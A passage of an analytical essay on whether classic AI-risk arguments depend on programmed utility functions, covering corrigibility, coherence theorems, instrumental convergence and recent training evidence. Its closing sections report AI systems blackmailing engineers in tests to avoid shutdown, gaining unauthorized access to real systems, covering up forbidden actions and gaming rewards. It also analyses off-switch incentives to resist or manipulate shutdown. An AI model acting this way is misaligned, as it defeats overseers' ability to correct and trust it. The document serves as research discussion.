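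MIRI's favourite example was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. No computer could do this, since by his estimate there were about $10^{120}$ lines to follow. But his description gave programmers an ideal to approximate, and in 1997 a program that searched through moves beat the world champion. MIRI wanted a similar description of a safe agent before anyone tried to build a practical one.

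Yudkowsky gave the same defence in a 2018 dialogue about rockets. His characters try to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an Earth with no atmosphere. They study the cannonball as a simple case, not as a way to travel, and argue that people who can't solve it shouldn't try to aim a real rocket at the moon.

These reasons for studying an agent with an explicit utility function apply even if nobody is expected to build one, provided the results carry over to the systems people do build. Shannon's results carried over because practical chess programs also searched through moves. It is much less clear what a theorem about an agent with a known goal implies for a network whose makers can't identify its goal.

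Yudkowsky's talk at Stanford in May 2016 contains both uses. He began with circular preferences to explain why anyone should talk about utility functions. He then retold *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* with a robot that has to fill a cauldron. Its utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and its program picks the action with the highest expected score. Here the function is a component that somebody has written, and it doesn't account for flooding the workshop.

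He then asked how to write a utility function for a robot with an off switch. A first attempt awards 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the switch, and 1 for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and can always shut down. Its expected utility is then 0.9 if the switch isn't pressed and 1 if it is, so the robot has a reason to get somebody to press it. If the designers reduce the reward for shutting down to 0.5, the robot has a reason to stop them from pressing the switch. If they set the reward to exactly 0.9, the robot is indifferent, but only until its chance of filling the cauldron changes.

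"Corrigibility", a 2015 MIRI paper, studied utility functions that make this adjustment automatically. These functions have their own faults. For example, an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

A solution to this problem would be a formula, useful only to people who could install it in a machine and know that the machine was following it. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a system trained on the right function might learn a different objective. This is the best evidence for the research claim, but it isn't evidence that MIRI expected companies to write goals by hand.

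Other people in the same community openly preferred explicit utility functions as a design. The LessWrong essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* argues that they are a misleading way to think about people but a good model "if we're talking about designing an AI", because designers want an AI to be predictable and to have stable preferences. The usual defence is close to the reverse, since it holds that a utility function describes any capable agent without anyone needing to design it in.

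A commenter defending Yudkowsky and Soares ran a web search of an Arbital mirror and got two results for "deep learning" and five pages of results for "utility function". The commenter took this to show that their case for danger had never rested on deep learning. A critic could cite the same figures as evidence that they were preoccupied with explicit goals.

The count supports neither conclusion very well. An article about training might say "neural network" or "gradient descent" instead. An article warning that nobody can write a good utility function counts the same as one that recommends writing one. The term's frequency also doesn't show whether an author was describing choices or designing a component. The count does show what vocabulary the site used, which modestly supports the research claim.

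### Agents that escape the pump

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite has the conclusion that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk choosing an option worse than another available to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed only what follows if an agent meets their conditions.

He concentrated on completeness. Suppose a robot can't rank cleaning the kitchen against cleaning the hall. It isn't indifferent between them, because a small improvement to either job wouldn't make the robot prefer that job. It prefers cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the kitchen and breaking a plate, but it can't rank either outcome against cleaning the hall. So it might swap the kitchen for the hall, then swap the hall for the kitchen with the broken plate, and end up worse off than when it began.

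Thornley proposes that the robot never accept anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the robot refuses the second swap and avoids the loss. But no utility function represents its preferences, because any function would have to rank the kitchen above or below the hall or give them exactly equal utility.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds after all when the aim is to predict what an AI will do. He instead finds the gap in the argument for continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any gamble that might lead to some dreaded outcome, however unlikely. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one. This is odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, since each penny buys a lower risk. One could add the premise that advanced AI will avoid this kind of behaviour as well as guaranteed losses, but Bales is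 sceptical.

He concludes that the simple argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, though subtler versions may work. He also thinks that the formal model may sometimes matter less than what sort of goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop. Those goals depend at least as much on training as on decision theory.

### A function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, accepted the theorem in 2018 but denied that it predicts anything dangerous. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if $U$ is 1 for the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 for every other history. So does the agent that pays 3 units to get A back, if its utility function gives the highest score to trading in a circle. An agent can therefore be perfectly coherent without pursuing a goal in any sense that would worry people.

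Defenders have two good replies. The first is that Yudkowsky's claim was conditional. He said that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that training would remove the strange utility functions. A system scored on what it achieves will lose points whenever it runs in circles, so it is unlikely to end up valuing running in circles for its own sake.

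Shah's conclusion holds against both, because each adds a premise that isn't in the theorem. Something, such as training or customers' demands, has to make the AI care about outcomes. He later thought this was more likely than he had in 2018, because deep reinforcement learning had turned out to be more promising than he expected. A commenter in *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* conceded that utility theory "doesn't constrain our predictions about behavior", but defended it as a way for people to represent their own preferences.

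The ambiguity can also mislead a careful defender. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On this definition, no change in the machine's behaviour could show that its goal had changed.

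He then describes a more powerful AI that reads the paperclip maximizer's goal in its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, it will get a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximizer accepts and rewrites its goal. But by the standard he applied to Lindenfors, its goal must have been "paperclips, until somebody makes a good enough offer" all along. The example also treats the goal as something stored, since another machine can read it and order it changed. The slip doesn't ruin his argument, but it could understandably lead a reader to think that someone wrote the goal by hand.

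### Committees and messy machines

Drexler objected that advanced AI need not be one agent. In his 2019 report, he expected superhuman abilities to come from many services, each with a limited task. Even if each service has consistent preferences, the whole system may not. Suppose three services rank three plans, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the system decides by majority vote, anyone who trades with it can run the money pump on it.

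Omohundro also noticed that inconsistency in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, and he expected such systems to become more rational over time. But the owners of the three services could stop the losses by limiting the number of swaps or letting one service decide, and neither change would give the whole system a goal of its own. A better reply to Drexler is that people want help with long projects, so they will pay somebody to join the services into an agent.

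In 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that his early writing on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent, had "focused too much on a very powerful abstraction" and too little on how messy such things become in the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake about consequentialism, by which they meant choosing actions for their consequences.

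Yudkowsky replied that calling the world messy is of little use unless you can say in which direction the messiness will shift the outcome. He thought his argument about self-improvement had been correct about its subject, but researchers had first got powerful systems another way, by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). Ngo answered that anyone who draws conclusions about the future from an abstraction also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant. Because of that hidden premise, he said, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky agreed ("Sure") and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

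The coherence arguments need a similar premise. They may be right about machines at the end of a long process of self-improvement, but people might build systems capable of great harm well before any of them is consistent enough for a single utility function to describe it.

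## Whether the risk arguments need programmed goals

An argument for catastrophe can work even if no single utility function describes the machine. Bostrom's central argument, taken apart, needs five things to be true:

- Orthogonality: a very capable machine could have almost any goal.
- A wrong goal: the goal it does have differs from what people want in a way that matters.
- Instrumental convergence: that goal gives it reason to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from interfering.
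- Stability: the goal lasts long enough for the machine to carry out its plans.
- Power: the machine becomes able to carry them out even if people resist.

The dependence claim is that at least one of these fails unless people write the goal by hand. The office-cleaning robot that chases dark patches is a convenient test because it is competent and nobody wrote its goal.

### The five steps with a learned goal

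Orthogonality is only about what is possible, so it applies to trained machines as well as programmed ones. But people often use it to support a stronger claim, that a capable machine will probably have a bad goal unless its makers take great care. How likely that is does depend on how machines get their goals, and most of the recent argument is about this.

A machine can have the wrong goal for several reasons, and taking a goal too literally is the one that depends most on the goal being written down. Pinker's dam controller floods the town because somebody gave it a goal that mentioned the water but not the town. The cleaning robot has the wrong goal even though it has no written goal to take literally. So this step can hold without a written goal, but an author who supported it only with stories about careless wishes would need another reason to believe it.

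Bostrom's reason was that a pointless goal is easier to code or to learn than a humane one. That is plausible for a machine that starts from nothing, but much less so for a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many examples of people being considerate and very few of anyone putting the calculation of pi above everything else.

Of the risk arguments, instrumental convergence depends least on who wrote the goal, but it does require a goal about the future. Suppose the owners plan to switch the cleaning robot off tonight, and it could prevent this by spending half of today locking them out. It values each day of cleaning at 1. If it cares only about today, cleaning is worth 1 and locking the door is worth 0.5, so it cleans. If it cares about the next 30 days, cleaning is still worth 1, but locking the door is worth 29.5, so it locks the door. A programmed robot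 and a trained one with the same goal would make the same choice. A robot that only had a habit of scrubbing dark patches would leave the door alone, because it doesn't compare plans. Training can produce habits like that, so a critic can fairly ask for evidence that a trained machine has persistent goals before accepting the argument's conclusion.

The classical writers also argued that a machine would protect its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. This applies to a learned goal if the machine understands that it has one and that people might alter it. But a learned goal may be easier to dislodge because further training can change it, which gives engineers more chances to correct a bad goal or spoil a good one. Even so, the risk argument only requires the goal to last as long as the machine's plan.

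A machine's power depends on how capable it becomes, what people connect it to, and how much warning they get, not on where its goal came from.

Weakening one step does not necessarily break the argument. Suppose a reader accepts orthogonality and gives the other four steps chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Then the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If learning from human data cuts the chance of a dangerously wrong goal from 0.8 to 0.2, the total falls to 2.5%. That would be a strong reason to worry less, but the dependence claim holds only if the total falls to almost nothing.

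### Aims that develop along with abilities

The paperclip story starts with a machine that is already highly intelligent, and its goal seems to have come from a separate source. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that training shapes a machine's abilities and goals together. This would make a very capable machine with an absurd goal less likely than the older thought experiments suggest.

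A robot scored only for removing dirt will tear up a carpet to get at the dust underneath, long before it is highly intelligent. Nobody will buy it, so the engineers will change the score and train it again. By the time it can look after a whole building, they will have corrected its aims many times.

Garfinkel's argument adds a mechanism to Pinker's point about testing, and it has a similar limit, since engineers can correct only the faults that show up while the robot is weak. The coin-seeking game agent became more skilled, but its goal did not improve because nothing in its training exposed the mistake. The argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that engineers would build a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but much less reason to doubt that they would build one whose goals match theirs only in the situations they happened to check.

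Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, made a more specific argument about data in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that it would be difficult to get an AI to copy a strawberry, accurate to the cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope answered that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying strawberries either. He argued that in deep learning, progress on instilling a tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. There are many examples of people following instructions and acting on human values, and roughly none of people duplicating strawberries, so he concluded that training methods are much better at producing some goals than others. Pope was glad of this because he didn't want a method that could easily turn a language model into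 an agent obsessed with paperclips.

Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, applied similar reasoning in 2024 to arguments that count possible goals. In the four-pixel example of Yudkowsky's point about labelled pictures, 16 rules fit every label, but only one gets all the remaining pictures right. If training picked one of these rules at random, it would succeed one time in 16, and with larger pictures practically never. But trained networks routinely classify new pictures well, so training must strongly favour some rules. Belrose and Pope concluded that the sheer number of possible bad goals is no evidence that training will produce one.

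The objection to counting arguments is correct. However, a network's usual success on new pictures that resemble its training pictures doesn't settle the worrying case, in which two different goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation anyone tried.

Pope also thinks we can learn almost nothing about training from the analogy with evolution, because evolution could adjust only people's reward circuits, whereas training adjusts the network itself. People learn to seek out ice cream because eating it activates those circuits, so his lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he doesn't think this will be easy.

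The coin agent counts against that advice because its makers had followed it. Running to the right was never a bad action in training. But the agent also supports Pope, because occasionally moving the coin during training removed most of the problem. His advice works if the bad action occurs in training and somebody recognizes it as bad.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, put the same view more bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025): "You do get what you train for." They were answering the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. As an example, they said that a person raised in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to think so too. They added that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and extreme flattery, looks human rather than alien.

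A reader replied that a goal needn't be alien to be dangerous, since an ordinary person who became superintelligent might also bring disaster. Wanting things for oneself is a very human motive, and a machine could pick it up from human writing without anyone programming it. Barnett and colleagues answer this better in their discussion of power. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that stage, people can find their faults and correct them. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether engineers wrote the goals by hand.

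### Language models that know what people mean

Two years earlier, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett had asked what GPT-4 implied for the old worry about specifying human values. He accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and addressed a separate problem that MIRI called value identification. A solution would be a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. Somebody could then, at least hypothetically, connect that function to a machine that maximizes it.

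Barnett argued that GPT-4 was close to providing a usable specification of human values. The man with the Outcome Pump couldn't put into words everything that was wrong with blowing his mother out of a burning building. GPT-4 can tell that this is a bad way to rescue her, and it gives its answer in a form that people can read and use. Barnett thought models would soon make such judgments about as well as an ordinary person, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

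Barnett supported the historical part with quotations. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk Soares retold the story of the enchanted broom that floods the workshop, called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out things Mickey Mouse cared about. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quoted, said it was implausible to write out people's full intentions even for simple tasks, so a machine would have to learn them, and its makers would also have to build it to pursue them.

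Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made what engineers had to get into the AI's *preferences* larger and more intricate, and that getting it into the AI's predictions was the easy part. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but gives no reason to expect that it will.

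Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Bensinger, whose 2013 post Yudkowsky's side often cites, had conceded part of Barnett's point. He said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would be so good at language before it could match people in general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

Barnett has the stronger argument about the history. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", which is hard to reconcile with the view that communication was always the easy part. But Yudkowsky is right that a function for judging outcomes doesn't make a machine care about the judgements.

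Readers of the post debated how much the function matters. One observed that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and knows less about the decision, while a language model can be part of the machine that decides.

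That is an advantage, but a model that usually scores plans accurately may become unreliable when a powerful planner searches for plans it scores highly. If the model scores one plan in a million wrongly and the planner examines a billion plans, about a thousand will have wrong scores. If some of those scores are the highest, the planner will choose one of those plans.

A further objection is that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Suppose training favours simpler goals, so that a goal which takes $k$ bits to describe gets a weight of $2^{-k}$. In a crude model of the world, "do what people want" might take 20 bits and "look as if you are doing what people want" might take 18, which makes the bad goal four times as likely as the good one. In a much better model they might take 10 bits and 8, and the ratio would be the same. Different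 numbers could just as easily favour the good goal. The ratio depends on the difference between the two description lengths, and we can't infer that difference from the fact that GPT-4 understands people.

When Barnett restated his point a year later, he recalled a common belief around 2015, particularly on LessWrong, that designers would give an AI one specific goal and the AI would follow it to its logical extreme. People often pictured a utility function hardcoded in a language like Python or C++, though they also used English instructions as illustrations. He noted that language models usually do what the user meant.

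This adds one more recollection to the historical evidence, and its point about literal misreading is largely right for present models. Someone who asks one for help with a paperclip business gets a business plan. A risk argument that rests only on machines taking requests too literally fails when the machine has learned to interpret requests as people do. To that extent, it is true that the risk arguments depend on programmed goals.

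### Machines that imitate people

The machine least like the classical one is an imitator, whose only task is to behave as a person would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A machine that took control and let everybody die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human. Because training pushes an imitator towards being a good one, they think an advanced imitator would very probably not cause extinction.

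Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, one of which they trace to something Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In that argument, a machine may have to decide what to think about in order to predict people well. Some part of it could make these decisions with the aim of predicting accurately, realize that more computers would help, and set out to control humanity to get them. Nobody would have programmed this goal, so the argument is further evidence against the textual claim if Cohen and Hutter have reconstructed it fairly.

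They reply that such a part needs some idea of what its choices do. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation in progress, so the simplest idea that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else. To plan a takeover, it would have to take seriously a more complicated idea, that its choices can also change the world outside the computer, although it has never seen that happen. Its only goal is also a short-term one, an accurate prediction, and Cohen and Hutter point out that the argument for seeking control is most plausible for long-term goals.

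Cohen and Hutter's case is strong for a machine trained only to imitate people. It leaves open what the machine would do in a situation with no human example to imitate, such as running as a million copies at high speed. More importantly, companies train language models by reward after training them to imitate, and Cohen and Hutter themselves think some other types of AI are worth worrying about.

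### A reward function written in Python

Steven Byrnes, who had criticized LeCun's cost module, thinks the critics describe today's language models fairly but draw the wrong conclusion about the future. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that these models seem nice mainly because of how they learn from text. Training a model on a passage where the next letter is "a" makes it more likely to write "a" in that position. People don't copy what they observe so directly. Someone who watches a skateboarder may or may not want to try it, and is less likely to if they despise the skateboarder.

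Byrnes gives a partly made-up example of how much a model's ability owes to this process. The chance that a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem might be $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after it has learned to imitate text, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Imitation doubles the chance about 156 times, and the later training by reward doubles it only about eight more times.

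He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, one that learns as he thinks brains do, through reward and without this direct imitation. Its desires would come from its reward function, which engineers would write "in Python (or whatever), not in natural language". So he thinks the failures of the literal genie will come "roaring back". Reward-trained programs have already failed this way on a small scale. One, for example, paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

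One obvious remedy is to replace the code with a trained judge of good and bad behaviour. Byrnes thinks this works for language models because developers use the judge gently, to choose among habits the model already has. A machine that had to learn everything from the judge would exploit the judge's mistakes much more. The judge's scores also can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things".

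In Byrnes's argument, people write the training objective, but he says the machine's desires may not match it, so this isn't strictly a programmed goal. His argument shows that a kind of literal misreading can happen without one, provided that people write the training objective and the machine learns well enough to exploit it. This weakens the critics' argument from language models, whose good behaviour depends heavily on a method of learning that future machines may not use.

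Byrnes is less worried than many about a machine that learns the wrong goal from a correct score. If it keeps learning while it works, the score corrects it soon after each mistake. A cleaning robot that scrubs a black rug, for example, will get a low score and stop. He makes an exception for actions that nobody can undo and for things the machine deliberately avoids trying. For example, a robot that rewires its own scoring system never receives the low score that would have taught it not to.

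All this depends on his forecast. A year and a half later, the most capable public systems are still language models. But a weaker form of his reasoning applies to them, because he expects them to grow more dangerous if they get more of their ability from reward and less from human text.

### What training has produced so far

The coin agent trained by Langosco and colleagues remains the clearest demonstration that the second step can hold without a programmed goal. It refutes the strongest form of the dependence claim, that a machine can't competently pursue the wrong goal unless somebody wrote that goal down. It doesn't show how often large systems learn wrong goals, and because the agent can only run and jump, it has no opportunity to seek power.

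More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and hadn't covered situations where a model uses software tools on its own. In those situations, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

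The first remedy was to train a model on about 10,000 examples, similar to the tests, in which an AI passes up the chance to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Another set of examples worked as well with a twenty-eighth of the data, although it looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate went back up to 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

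This gives Pope's view some support, because the researchers changed how a model behaved in situations quite unlike its training by showing it good reasoning, without having to list forbidden acts. But training directly on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, even when it improved the test scores. The model had learned to behave well in the kinds of cases its developers checked, and the same problem limits Garfinkel's argument.

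The blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seems. A machine might resist being switched off because it has reasoned that resisting serves its goal, or because it was trained on many stories in which AIs do so. Kutasov and colleagues think the second explanation is closer to the truth. If so, the behaviour came from learned expectations about AI, and better stories helped by changing those expectations.

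Some real-world incidents fit the classical step better. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems on three occasions. The company was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and a mistake in the test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". People set the tasks but hadn't programmed that willingness into the models. However, the tasks ended with the tests, while the argument for catastrophe requires a lasting goal.

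Tests that a model passes are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a report on using AI agents to improve alignment training, warns that such tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world. The researchers also hadn't checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training by reward. Kutasov and colleagues found that their own improvements survived some further training of this kind, which is modest evidence that a good learned goal can be stable.

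Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers and now works at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a median human would want, he thought he would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because experiments on today's models measure how often they behave badly with today's abilities, but not what a much more capable model would do if it could win a conflict with people.

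Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved, for example by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, now spends much more of its time on immediate safety problems, including finding the causes of such incidents.

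Lindsey also worries that people will learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An engineer could look up a programmed goal in the code, but Lindsey's team increasingly has to examine the activity inside the network to find out what a trained model is trying to do.
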